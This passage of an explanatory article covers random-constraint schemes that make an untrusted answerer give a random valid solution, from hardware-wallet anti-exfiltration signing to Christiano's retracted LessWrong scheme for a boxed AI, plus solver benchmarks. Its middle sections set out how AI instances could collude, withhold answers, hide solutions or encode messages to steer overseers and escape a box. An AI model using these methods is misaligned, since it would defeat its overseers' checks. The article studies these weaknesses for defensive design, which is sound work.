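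Mixing in the host's randomness works for nonces because almost every number in the right range is acceptable. But adding a random string to a solution of a hard formula would almost never give another solution. The method can therefore randomise arbitrary choices an answerer makes along the way, but usually not the answer itself.

### What the device can still control

Once the host has revealed t, the device can work out the signature before sending it, so it can fake a failure to avoid sending certain signatures. *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures* (Teşeleanu, 2021) describes Yvo Desmedt's version of this, in which the signer stops unless part of the signature is even or odd as required, so that every signature it sends carries one secret bit.

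Wuille and the wallet developers acknowledge this leak. Their main defence is for the host to retry only with the same t, because a new t would give the device another chance at a favourable signature. If the device keeps failing, the host should warn the user. Poelstra and Nick estimate that leaking a key this way would take at least about 40 visible failures. *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, part of the documentation for the wallet library libwally, puts the number above 100 and suggests that users consider moving their money after about 20. Failures with the same key add up even if the user replaces the device.

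Some developers would accept a larger leak for convenience. The five-step exchange needs two round trips, and users who keep their device offline have to transfer each message by hand, for example as a QR code. A Bitcoin Optech (2024) report published two weeks after the first describes a proposal to use the one-round method in the third row of the table. Each extra bit that the device controls doubles the number of nonces it has to try, so it can't leak everything in one signature. Wuille still prefers two rounds because they stop this leak completely.

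The device could instead compute the nonce from the key and the message by a fixed rule. This has the same problem as asking for the first solution in dictionary order, because the host can't confirm that the device followed the rule unless it has the key. Users could repeat the calculation on a second trusted device, but Poelstra and Nick call this dangerous and impractical. Developers are still pursuing both approaches. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists draft standards from 2026 for choosing nonces jointly, and another for nonces set by a fixed rule that would make leaks detectable.

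Neither approach covers choices that the device made earlier. In a reply to Wuille, Tim Ruffing pointed out that a malicious device could generate a key that its manufacturer can predict. Even if the device then followed the signing protocol perfectly, the manufacturer could still take the money. Ruffing was reluctant to deploy protected signing without similar protection for creating keys, and suggested the host and device could also use commitments to choose the key together.

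## What scheme was proposed for an untrusted AI, and why was it withdrawn?

In December 2010 Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to get a solution from a hostile AI without letting it choose which one. He had already described, in a post on the online forum LessWrong titled *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, how to run an AI in encrypted form so that people see its output only if that output passes an automatic test. He conceded there that if a question has several solutions, the AI can still influence people by choosing which one to give. His next post on the forum, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, tries to remove that influence with rewards and random constraints.

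### One bit per question

The post imagines a genie in a bottle that is far cleverer than any human and wants to destroy civilisation. The owner of the bottle can release the genie into another world, where it can't affect ours, or destroy it, and the genie cares about this more than anything else. The AI equivalent is a system that wants someone to press its reward button before anyone presses its punishment button. The owner can create as many new instances of the AI as necessary, and each question works as follows:

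1. The owner asks a new instance for a string that passes a certain test.
2. The instance sends a string to a program called the filter, which tests it.
3. After a fixed time, such as ten minutes, the filter reports "solved" or "not solved" and reveals nothing else.
4. The owner destroys the instance and presses the reward button if the report was "solved", or the punishment button if it wasn't.

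The fixed time prevents the instance from sending a signal by answering early or late. The instance can't fake a "solved" because the filter tests the string itself. It can only lie by withholding a solution it could have found, which would lose it the reward. The owner also punishes instances whose question has no solution, but they can't affect the result, since nothing they send could pass the filter.

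One commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. Others replied that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, whereas checking a given proof is simple.

### Recovering a solution bit by bit

These one-bit reports are enough to recover a whole proof. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then one of length 2, and so on until the filter reports "solved". The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the AI finds one, the owner next asks for one that begins with 00, and if not, for one that begins with 1. Repeating this for each bit gives the shortest proof the AI can find, or the first in dictionary order if it can find several of that length.

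In the six-solution example, the filter reports "solved" for the prefixes 0 and 00 and "not solved" for 000 and 0010, so the answer must be 0011. Christiano's scheme enforces the rule "submit the first solution" with rewards instead of a proof that no earlier solution exists. If every instance finds a solution whenever it can, "not solved" means the AI can't find one.

This takes about two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to find the text. At ten minutes per question, a proof of a trillion bits would take about 38 million years.

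### Two binary searches

A faster version needs only about 80 questions for a proof of that length. It uses binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each question. The owner first asks for a proof of at most half a trillion bits. Depending on the report, the owner next asks for at most a quarter or at most three-quarters of a trillion. A trillion is about 2^40, so 40 questions are enough to find the length.

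There may still be a huge number of proofs of that length. The owner draws a list of random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, and uses a second binary search to find how many of them one proof can satisfy at once. Among N proofs, one can usually satisfy about log₂ N constraints. That number is at most a trillion here, so the search takes another 40 questions. One last instance then receives the constraints that one proof can satisfy together, and if its message passes, the filter releases all of it. The 80 questions would take about 13 hours, or less if the owner asked some in parallel.

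For choosing 20 items out of 40, a typical search with parity constraints might go like this:

| Constraints, from the start of the list | Survivors on average | Filter's report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 131,000 | solved |
| 30 | 128 | solved |
| 35 | 4 | solved |
| 38 | 0.5 | not solved |
| 36 | 2 | solved |
| 37 | 1 | solved |

The owner now knows that some solution satisfies the first 37 constraints and that none satisfies the first 38. The AI's replies therefore suggest that N is roughly 2^37, or 137 billion. A constraint drawn without such an estimate can't guarantee a chance of isolation better than order 1/n.

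The search does better than a checker who knows N exactly and fixes the number of constraints in advance, because it adapts to the constraints drawn. If many solutions are scattered at random, the last stage with any survivors has exactly one about 72% of the time. In the six-solution example, this happens 63% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed number of constraints. The filter makes this adaptation possible by hiding the answers given in the early stages, where many solutions survive.

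In a comment, Christiano wrote that one or two solutions would remain, and that with care the chance of error would be negligible. He didn't give the details, but it would be enough to add one more question of the same kind, asking a new instance for two different proofs that satisfy all the constraints. If the filter reports "solved", the owner draws a new list and searches again. If the solutions are scattered, this takes about 1.4 lists on average.

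Christiano described the result as a uniformly random proof. This is exactly true in the six-solution example. In less symmetrical problems, parity constraints can favour some solutions, but the AI cannot control which ones.

### The solutions an AI can find

The scheme chooses among the proofs that the AI can find, which may be only a few of those that exist. Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, suggested instead asking the AI just once for a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could prove theirs was the shortest proof. He only wanted the shortest proof the AI could find, and he admitted that this made it "extremely subtle" to formalise the claim that the AI has no influence.

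One reason is that the proofs an AI can find may depend on the question. Extra constraints make the search harder, so an AI instance might find a proof that satisfies 20 constraints but none that satisfies 30, even if thousands exist. The binary search would then stop too early, and the AI's search method would determine which of the many remaining proofs the owner gets.

Choosing a valid text at random also favors arguments that can be worded in more ways. Suppose the AI knows two arguments of the same length, one with 40 places where either of two wordings would work and the other with 30. The first has 2^40 valid versions and the second has 2^30, so the first is 1,024 times more likely to be chosen. The way the AI looks for proofs can therefore affect the result even if no instance ever withholds a proof.

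### Could the instances work together?

Most of the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* concerned whether the instances would answer whenever they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, used timeless decision theory to argue that they could coordinate without communicating. In this theory, an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what similar agents decide. The instances could predict that they are all in similar situations and settle on a plan that stands out to all of them. They wouldn't need to share goals, as long as each did better by coordinating. Treutlein (2023) later formally modeled a related idea in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, where agents with different values and no contact cooperate because each agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too.

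In the six-solution example, suppose the instances are trying to make the search end at 1100. The instance asked about strings beginning with 0 withholds its solution, and so does the next one, which is asked about strings beginning with 10. Both give up their rewards. The remaining instances answer honestly, and the search ends at 1100. The instances don't have to exchange messages, because each can work out from its own question what the filter reported earlier.

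A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that all the instances might think of the same plan: aim for the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message. Each instance would withhold its proof if the question excluded that harmful proof. The plan also works against random constraints, since the instances can act as if only the proofs they favour existed.

Christiano replied that his scheme would work even if the instances could talk freely. An instance that withholds a proof suffers its worst outcome, and nothing the others do later can make up for that. The commenter jimrandomh compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. In Christiano's scheme, each instance would rather all of them were honest than all of them withheld their proofs, so they have no reason to cooperate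 against the owner.

This reply depends on what the instances want. The commenter nshepperd imagined instances that want to make paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could all withhold ordinary proofs and release only a proof whose hidden content leads people to build a free AI that makes some of each. If each instance valued that more than avoiding punishment, they would all do it. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, and said he needed an AI that values the owner's reward now above world domination later.

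Vladimir Nesov objected that if the rewards already make the AI honest, the owner could just ask in plain English for the shortest proof it can find. If they don't, splitting the question among many instances won't help, because the instances can act as a single decision-maker. Christiano answered that the owner can't reward honesty about the shortest proof without being able to detect lies, whereas a filter can easily tell whether an instance has supplied a proof. His design makes the reward easier to administer, but it doesn't resolve Nesov's objection about coordinated instances.

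### Would the rewards work?

Christiano's post mentions one way the rewards could fail. An AI might make a future AI's escape possible and accept punishment now, trusting that future AI to press its reward button many times. To prevent this, the AI must care only about which button someone presses first. jimrandomh, who defended the logic of the scheme, thought such assumptions were very unlikely to hold in practice. For example, an AI that took over the universe might be able to undo its punishment in some unforeseen way.

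Another commenter, DanArmak, pointed out that the AI's goal would also have to stay the same while the AI rewrote itself to become more intelligent, and that ensuring this might be the hardest part of building a safe AI. Christiano believed this would be much easier with a simple goal, such as getting a button pressed, than with a full description of human values.

He later added a note to the post saying that the problem was the argument about rewards, because relying on it would first require a way to prove statements of the form "a rational agent will do X". He gave the example of an AI that wants its reward button pressed but suspects it is in a simulation. The AI might refuse to earn the reward because it fears that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI refuses.

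### The retraction

In about 2012, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme, citing a thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An AI that wants paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, which means it controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples AI now asks for control. Before either AI knew the digit, both would have wanted to agree to swap, because each would have had an even chance of getting 10^20 of what it wants instead of 10^10. But once the digit is known, the paperclip AI can only lose by keeping the agreement.

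Wei Dai suggested that the instances could make a similar commitment before searching for a proof, when they don't yet know whether they will find one. Christiano had argued that an instance that has found a proof gains nothing by withholding it. But an instance that hasn't started searching may expect to fail and be punished anyway. If the shortest proof has ten million bits, for example, the slow version punishes 9,999,999 honest instances before one succeeds. Before searching, an instance could therefore find it attractive to agree to help an AI escape, if the escaped AI could compensate all the punished instances. An instance that keeps such commitments would still withhold its proof after finding one.

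Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. He thought the problem as he had stated it was too vague to be a meaningful challenge. He said the same difficulties would arise in better-defined situations, such as one with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. He added a second note to the post, saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it, who had warned that an AI reasoning about the world outside its box might conspire with other AIs or act just as people were about to shut it off.

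These objections defeat the claim that rewards will make each instance solve the problem whenever it can, but they don't affect the counting argument. If every report of "not solved" is true, two binary searches still find the length and the right number of constraints, and the last message is close to a random choice among the solutions the AI can find. The owner needs a reason other than the rewards to trust these reports.

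### Later proposals

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, posted on LessWrong in August 2022, replaces the rewards with interactive proofs. The AI must prove each "no" to a verifier inside the box, and only the verifier's result comes out. The owner can recover the shortest solution that comes first in dictionary order, much as in Christiano's slow version. Random constraints are unnecessary because the proofs enforce the fixed rule. But the author didn't know how much computation the AI would need for these proofs, and thought its ability to strategically refuse to give them might be fatal to the scheme.

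Other proposals for checking untrusted AI let it choose among valid answers. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, for example, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) require a machine-checkable proof with each output. Before acting on the output, the user commits to both in a permanent record, which later shows what the user relied on.

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, makes the opposite assumption to Yudkowsky's. The protocol isolates several very different superintelligent AIs, has them judge one another's proofs that they are safe, and trusts the largest group whose judgments consistently agree. Negozio compares this to asking students who claim to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre which tyre it was. Honest students will name the same tyre, but liars who can't confer probably won't. However, Negozio also expects the boxed AIs to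 predict how people will treat them after the first release and adjust their behaviour. AIs that can do this might also predict one another, which is the only contact Yudkowsky's objection requires.

No later proposal appears to have revived Christiano's full scheme. The closest is Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer*, which uses a random hash constraint to rule out dangerous answers. It doesn't rely on rewards, but the coordination objection came up again in the comments. One commenter suggested scrapping every AI that fails to answer, then worried that the replacements might cooperate with the scrapped AIs in a long-term plan to break out and reward them. Fischer replied that this would take a kind of perfect coordination, because the AIs would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people could find the answers with the help of other AIs. If they predicted wrong,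 people could catch them withholding answers.

Another commenter proposed starting with a constraint so strict that nothing passes and loosening it until a proof appears, leaving the AI only a couple of bits of choice. This is a step-by-step version of Christiano's second search. Fischer warned that the approach would be quite dangerous if the AI deceptively withheld answers, since each false "no result" would lead the owner to loosen the constraint further.

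## What can the answerer still steer by refusing or hiding answers?

Christiano's scheme failed because the owner had no good reason to believe a report of "not solved". Other schemes that use random constraints have the same weakness. When a draw leaves exactly one solution, the answerer can't swap it for another, but it can withhold that solution and hope for a better draw. It can also act from the start as if the only solutions were the ones it prefers. And if the same answer can be written in many ways, a constraint may single out one wording without choosing fairly between answers.

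### Refusing until a favourite survives

Suppose the answerer favours a fraction β of the solutions. Each draw leaves exactly one solution with chance q, and every solution is equally likely to be the one. A favourite is then the sole survivor with chance βq. If the checker allows T draws and the answerer refuses everything else, it delivers a favourite with chance

1 − (1 − βq)^T.

With β = 1% and q = 1/4, a favourite comes up once in 400 draws on average. If the checker allows 1,000 draws, the answerer gets a favourite accepted 92% of the time. Each accepted favourite is valid and the only survivor of its draw, so even a proof of uniqueness wouldn't reveal the steering.

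The answerer does better still if the checker can't tell when several solutions survive. If the solutions are scattered at random and the constraints are on the strict side, q = 1/4 means that an average of about 0.36 solutions survive each draw. At least one favourite then survives in about 0.36% of draws instead of 0.25%, which raises the 92% to 97%.

Refusal works much faster when there are few solutions. In the six-solution example, 1100 survives three parity constraints in one draw in eight. An answerer that refuses every other solution has a 74% chance of getting 1100 accepted within ten draws, while a fair choice would pick it one time in six.

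Refusing gives the answerer this much power only because the checker draws new random constraints after a refusal. In the pseudo-deterministic proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, asking again leads to the same canonical solution, so a dishonest prover can withhold that solution but can't get the checker to accept a different one.

### Limiting the number of draws

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of draws. For β = 1% and q = 1/4, the cap has these effects:

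| Draws allowed | Honest answerer returns an answer | Refusing answerer delivers a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 68% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 94% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 99% | 3.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 92% |

The limit in the last column applies to every strategy. An answerer could refuse 15 draws and then submit whatever survives the 16th to avoid looking uncooperative, but this doesn't raise its chance of delivering a favourite. If the checker sets the cap so that an honest answerer fails 1% of the time, a refusing answerer's chance of delivering a favourite is at most about 4.6β, however strict the constraints are.

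That protects well against rare favourites, but not against a preference that half the solutions satisfy. For β = 1/2, the answerer still gets a solution it prefers 88% of the time under a cap of 16 draws. The checker must also give up on the question when it reaches the cap. If it asks the same question again later, the answerer gets another 16 draws.

Extra constraints make it rarer for a second answer to survive, but they also make refusals harder to detect. If a quarter of draws should produce an answer, an honest answerer stays silent for 16 draws in a row only 1% of the time, so a longer silence is suspicious. If only one draw in 64 should produce an answer, it takes about 290 silent draws in a row to be equally suspicious.

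An answerer that refuses only occasionally is harder to catch. If it withholds one answer in ten, the checker needs about 2,700 draws in the first case and 57,000 in the second to see a shortfall of three standard deviations. The checker also has to know how often an honest answerer would reply, which depends on N.

The timing of a refusal can carry information too. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that a false "no" lets an AI communicate bits of its choice. Which draw the answerer replies to can convey at most about four bits if there are at most 16 draws, and almost ten if there are 1,000.

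### Making refusal costly

The checker could instead demand a proof whenever the answerer reports that nothing survived. The answerer then can't falsely report that a draw is empty. But with an average of 1/64 survivors per draw, an honest answerer must prove about 63 draws empty for each answer it returns, and any of these proofs may be enormous.

*Randomness and Counting* distinguishes algorithms that may falsely report that no solution exists from algorithms that fail only by answering "don't know". Requiring a proof that no solution exists rules out false reports, but a dishonest answerer can still say "don't know". The checker has to accept that answer sometimes, because an honest answerer with limited ability will sometimes find neither a solution nor a proof.

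Penalties avoid the need for proofs. Suppose each draw without an answer costs the answerer c, and an accepted favourite is worth V more to it than any other accepted answer. With no cap, waiting for a favourite takes 1/(βq) draws on average, while submitting the first sole survivor takes 1/q. The extra wait is worth the cost only if

V > c/(βq).

For q = 1/4, V must therefore exceed 400 penalties when β = 1%, but only eight when β = 1/2. An honest answerer also incurs about three penalties per answer in this example, or 63 with the stricter constraints, for failures it can't avoid.

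A commenter on Christiano's scheme suggested adding a punishment for lying that is worse than the one for failing. The checker could apply it only if someone later found a solution that the answerer had said did not exist.

### Pretending that fewer solutions exist

A checker who doesn't know N may look for the right number of constraints by trial, as Christiano's second binary search does. The answerer then has a better strategy than refusing random draws, because it can pick its favourite solutions at the start and reply honestly about only those.

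Choosing 20 items out of 40 has 138 billion solutions. If the answerer admits only one solution in 1,024, about 135 million remain, and the search stops at about 27 constraints instead of the 37 or so it would need with an honest answerer. The final answer is close to a random choice among the admitted solutions, and no other solution can win. In the six-solution example, an answerer that admits only 1100, 1010 and 1001 ensures that item 1 is always chosen, while the checker sees what looks like a normal search on a question with three solutions.

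Refusing to answer until a favoured solution survived would take thousands of draws here. Hiding solutions takes no more draws than an honest search, because the checker responds to each false "no" by loosening the constraints instead of drawing equally strict ones. If the answerer favours 1% of the solutions, the search ends with about seven fewer constraints than it would with honest answers. A single answerer that remembers its earlier replies can easily stay consistent, but separate instances would have to coordinate.

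*A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) studies a similar difficulty. The verifier must obtain a random string together with its probability, but only the prover knows the distribution. A dishonest prover can secretly toss a coin, then behave honestly for a distribution that gives two strings equal chances if the coin lands heads, or for one that always gives the first string if it lands tails.

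The first string then comes up with probability 3/4. The verifier gets it with a stated probability of 1/2, which is wrong, although nothing in the exchange looks dishonest.

Holenstein and Künzler therefore prove a weaker guarantee, that on average a string doesn't come up much more often than its stated probability. An answerer that claims 135 million equally likely solutions can't make one of them come up far more often than one time in 135 million, but it can still leave out the other 99.9% of the real solutions.

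### Proving that a set is large

A checker could detect hidden solutions if it could verify how many solutions there are. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) gives a quick way to verify a lower bound on that number, but not an upper bound. Its protocol lets a prover show that a set is large, as long as each member has a proof of membership that is quick to check.

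Suppose a set has either at least 2K members or at most K, where K is a power of two, and the answerer claims that it has at least 2K. Garg, Oliveira and Saxena (2025), in *Primes via Zeros*, set out the exchange as follows:

1. The checker draws a pairwise independent hash function with 4K possible values, draws one of those values as a target, and sends both.
2. The answerer looks for a member of the set whose hash is the target, and sends it with the proof of membership.
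3. The checker accepts if the proof is valid and the hash is right.

Each member hits the target with chance 1/(4K), so if the set has at most K members, the chance that any of them hits it is at most 1/4. For a set of at least 2K members, UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) uses the earlier lower bound of λ − λ²/2 on the chance that at least one member hits the target. Any 2K members give λ = 1/2, so the answerer has at least a 3/8 chance of being able to reply.

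The checker can tell 3/8 from 1/4 by repeating the test. If it runs 300 tests and requires at least 93 successes, each kind of error has about a 1% chance. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) states the result in its usual form, with one message each way and at least a 2/3 chance of the right verdict in both cases.

With parity constraints, this is the same kind of draw as before, except that a surviving solution doesn't have to be the only one. To show that the six-solution example has at least four solutions rather than at most two, the checker uses three constraints. At least one of the six solutions survives in 55% of draws, compared with 23% if there were only two solutions.

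Later versions need far fewer members. In *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments*, Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues show that about 135 members are enough to distinguish two sizes that differ by a factor of two, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of error.

The protocol stops the answerer from exaggerating N. Otherwise, a checker who believed the exaggerated figure would add too many constraints and then excuse the answerer's failure to reply. But the answerer can still make any set look small by not replying.

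### Why smallness is harder to prove

Some negative claims can be turned into claims that a set is large. To prove that two graphs with ten vertices are different, even after relabelling, UIC's lecture uses the set of all graphs that relabelling either one can produce. If neither graph has any symmetries, this set contains 7,257,600 graphs when the two are different and 3,628,800 when they are the same. For symmetrical graphs, the lecture adjusts the set to keep the factor of two. Proving that the set is large therefore proves that the graphs are different.

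Such a translation probably doesn't exist for formulas in general. Adding ten unused variables to a formula turns each solution into 1,024 solutions, so a proof that the new formula has fewer than 1,024 would show that the original has none. If a fixed number of messages could always prove this, then NP would be contained in coAM, the class of questions whose "no" answers have interactive proofs of that length. According to *A Note on the Hardness of Problems from Cryptographic Group Actions* (2022), the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The sum-check protocol avoids this limit by using more rounds, but the answerer must do far more computation.

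A checker can do better with a random solution that the answerer doesn't know. Holenstein and Künzler cite a protocol by Lance Fortnow that uses such a secret member to prove that a set is small. The checker sends a hash of the secret and asks the answerer to name it. Suppose the answerer claims 2^27 solutions and the checker uses a 34-bit hash. If the claim is true, the chance that another solution shares the secret's hash is less than 1%, so the answerer can name the secret. If there are really 2^37 solutions, about eight others share the hash, and the answerer guesses right only about one time in eight. However, a checker who already had a random solution would seldom need the answerer.

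When the checker knows N from another source, it can ask for nearly all the survivors of a loose constraint and pick one itself. By a standard lemma that Holenstein and Künzler use, if s solutions survive on average, the actual number differs from s by more than a fraction γ with a chance of at most

1/(γ²s).

With 138 billion solutions and 27 constraints, the average number of survivors, s, is 1,027. The checker could require at least 822 survivors, which is 80% of that average. An honest answerer falls short in at most 2.4% of draws, so refusals stand out. If 1% of all solutions are favourites, about ten of them survive on average. Even if the answerer lists every surviving favourite and hides as many other solutions as it can, favourites make up at most 1.25% of the list on average. This method requires the answerer to find 822 solutions and the checker to test them all.

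### Paying a second solver to find hidden answers

The checker can give the same constraints to a second solver and offer a reward for any survivor that the answerer didn't submit. In the concealment example above, the search stopped at 27 constraints, which leave about 1,000 solutions, so the second solver only has to find one that the answerer didn't submit. It also earns the reward if it finds a survivor after the answerer has reported none.

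This works only if the second solver is able and willing to find what the answerer hid. If a weaker system finds nothing, the answerer may still have hidden something. A second copy of the answerer would be equally able but probably have the same favourites, so it might value their success more than the reward. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt suggested making the AI instances' goals conflict, but the instances in nshepperd's example colluded despite wanting different things.

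If the second solver finds another solution, it is safer for the checker to discard the draw and start again than to use that solution as its answer, which would give the second solver the choice that the answerer lost. The second solver can still decide whether to force a redraw, but only when there is another survivor. With an average of 0.1 survivors per draw, this happens in at most 5% of the draws that leave any.

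A second solver can also claim the reward without finding a different answer. If the answerer submits a computer program, the second solver could rename the program's variables until another version meets the constraints. The checker would then discard a good draw because it counted two versions of the same program as different answers.

### Answers with many spellings

As with the two arguments in Christiano's scheme, an answer that can be written in more ways is more likely to be the one left. In a program, variable names alone can greatly change the odds. Suppose two programs pass all the checker's tests, one with three variables and the other with six, and every variable in a program needs a different single-letter name. The names can be chosen in 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways for the first program and 165,765,600 ways for the second. If the constraints leave one string, it is a version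 of the six-variable program about 10,626 times out of 10,627.

Comments can have an even larger effect. Suppose a program may have up to 1,000 characters, and a comment may fill any space the code leaves. A program ten characters shorter than its rival has room for ten more characters of comment. With 95 printable characters to choose from, it has about 6 × 10^19 times as many versions, so the seemingly random draw almost always picks the program with the shortest code.

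This bias doesn't require dishonesty, but an answerer can exploit spare wordings if the checker has overlooked them. Suppose the checker expects 138 billion different answers and draws 37 constraints. The answerer prefers a text with 60 places where either of two equally long wordings would work, so it has 2^60 versions. On average, about eight million of them satisfy all 37 constraints, and the chance that none does is below one in eight million.

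The answerer can find a version that satisfies the constraints without trying them one by one. Changing the wording at one place always flips the same bits, so each parity constraint on the text becomes a parity constraint on the 60 choices. This gives 37 linear equations with 60 unknowns, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. The answerer can therefore submit its favourite answer after almost any draw.

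Chaidos and colleagues face the same problem when they use proofs of largeness to show that many people signed a message. If one person can produce several valid signatures for the same message, a few signers can pass for many. Checking that the signatures in the proof come from different people doesn't prevent this, because the proof contains only a small sample and a cheat can keep generating signatures until a suitable sample comes up. Chaidos and colleagues therefore require a signature scheme in which each person has only one valid signature per message.

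### Fixing the format first

A checker can do something similar by permitting only one way to write each answer. For programs, it could ban comments, prescribe the spacing, and name the variables v1, v2, v3 and so on in order of first appearance. The two programs above would then have one version each. The checker has to apply the constraints to the standardised text. If it tests the original text and standardises it afterwards, it removes hidden messages, but the alternative wordings have already influenced which program was selected.

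Such rules can't remove every duplicate. A program can calculate x + x or 2 × x, and it can often run independent steps in a different order. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave the same way. Strict formats also hinder honest answerers, because a ban on comments blocks explanations of the code as well as hidden messages.

Short, structured answers are much easier to standardise. Each choice of 20 items out of 40 can be written as exactly one string of 40 bits. But someone still has to decide which details belong in the answer. Suppose the checker asks for two reviewers and a meeting date. If reviewers 1 and 2 are both free on nine dates, and reviewers 3 and 4 on only one, the first pair appears in nine times as many valid answers. The checker can avoid this by applying the constraints only to the choice of reviewers. The answerer still has to name a date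 to show that the pair can meet, but the checker discards it and chooses the date separately.

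## How do random constraints perform with real solvers and language models?

Finding the answer that satisfies the random constraints takes computation, even when each answer can be written in only one way. The best evidence on how much comes from programs that use random parity constraints to count a formula's solutions or sample from them. Because these programs use honest solvers, their results don't show how well the constraints work against an answerer that prefers some valid answers to others.

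### Counting solutions one cell at a time

*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces this way of counting back to Valiant's work on formulas with one solution. The best-known program is ApproxMC, which *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced. Ten parity constraints divide all possible strings into 2^10 = 1,024 cells, one for each combination of even and odd sums. ApproxMC picks a cell at random and lists the solutions in it, up to a set limit. If there are too many, it draws a new set with one more constraint, which doubles the number of cells. Once it finds a cell that is small but not empty, it estimates the total by multiplying the number of solutions in that cell by the number of cells.

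There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items out of 40. If the limit is 100 solutions per cell, 30 constraints are too few, because a cell holds about 128 solutions. With 31 constraints, a cell holds about 64. If the program finds 66 in a cell, it estimates the total as 66 × 2^31, or about 142 billion. It repeats the process with new constraints and reports the median estimate.

UniGen, a related program, samples solutions at random. It picks a cell of moderate size, lists the solutions in it and returns one at random. A checker does much the same when it asks for nearly all the solutions that satisfy a loose constraint and picks one itself.

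Both programs stop with dozens of solutions left, so a checker who wants a single survivor would need about six more constraints. But to confirm that a cell is small, the solver has to find every solution in it and prove there are no others, so the programs' running times already include work similar to proving that a survivor is unique.

### Results on benchmark formulas

Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, tested these programs on 661 problems, mostly from cryptography and software verification. Each run had one processor core and a one-hour limit. For counting, the target was an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with at least 80% probability.

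| Task | Program | Problems completed |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | ApproxMC | 640 |
| Exact count | Ganak | 418 |
| Approximate count, constraints on whole numbers | SMTApproxMC | 111 |
| 500 nearly uniform samples | UniGen | 641 |
| 500 samples, no guarantee of uniformity | CMSGen | 660 |

SMTApproxMC applies random constraints to whole numbers instead of single bits. UniGen took a median of 78.4 seconds to produce 500 samples, or about a sixth of a second each. CMSGen took 1.17 seconds because it adds randomness to the solver's decisions instead of using parity constraints. Statistical tests could not distinguish its samples from nearly uniform ones, but no theorem guarantees that they are nearly uniform.

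Improvements to the method have also made counting faster. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) describes a change, later included in ApproxMC6, that cuts the repetitions needed for a 99.9% chance of an accurate estimate from 117 to 19. On 1,890 benchmarks with a 5,000-second limit, the new version solved 204 more problems and ran about four times as fast. According to *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025), ApproxMC7 is faster still, but its guarantee applies only when the allowed error is more than a factor of two.

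These averages hide large differences between formulas. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) ran ApproxMC's central step nine times on each formula, with a limit of 30 seconds per run. Some of the results were:

| Formula | Variables the constraints cover | Solutions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| or-50-10-2-UC-20 | 100 | 2^25.4 | 0.04 s |
| leader_sync4_32 | 100 | 2^100 | 0.45 s |
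| or-60-20-7-UC-30 | 120 | 2^37.6 | 3.26 s |
| blasted_case209 | 122 | 2^88 | 6.09 s |
| or-50-5-2 | 100 | 2^50 | no run finished |
| or-100-10-10 | 200 | 2^100 | no run finished |

The second formula is easy because all 2^100 settings of those variables are solutions, so the solver has little to do beyond satisfying the parity constraints. The formula or-50-5-2 has the same number of variables and far fewer solutions, but the solver has to satisfy the formula and the constraints together. A checker can't tell from the size of a question whether an honest answerer will need a fraction of a second or fail.

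### Why long constraints slow a solver down

A SAT solver tries values for some variables and works out which other values they force. Short clauses help because they force values early. A clause of three variables forces the value of the third once the other two fail to satisfy it. A parity constraint forces nothing until all but one of its variables have values. A random parity constraint on 100 variables includes about 50 of them, so the solver may set 49 before the constraint forces a value, and may then have to undo a choice it made near the start.

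*Approximate Model Counting, Sparse XOR Constraints and Minimum Distance* (Boreale and Gorla, 2019) explains that the method depends on how well the solver handles parity constraints, and that this depends heavily on the constraints' length. ApproxMC uses CryptoMiniSat, a solver that can add parity constraints together. Suppose one constraint says that x1 + x2 + x3 is odd and another says that x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 is odd. Neither forces any value by itself, but adding them shows that x4 is 0. This technique, Gaussian elimination, solves parity constraints quickly on their own, but combining them with the formula's ordinary clauses is difficult.

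Constraints can sometimes be shortened without any loss. In many formulas, a few variables determine all the others, as the inputs of a circuit determine its internal values. Two different solutions must differ in at least one of those few variables, so the constraints only need to use them. If 40 variables out of 1,000 determine the rest, a random constraint includes about 20 variables instead of 500. Shaw and Meel used a program called Arjun to find such variables, and ApproxMC solved 473 more of their 661 problems with Arjun than without it.

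### Sparse constraints

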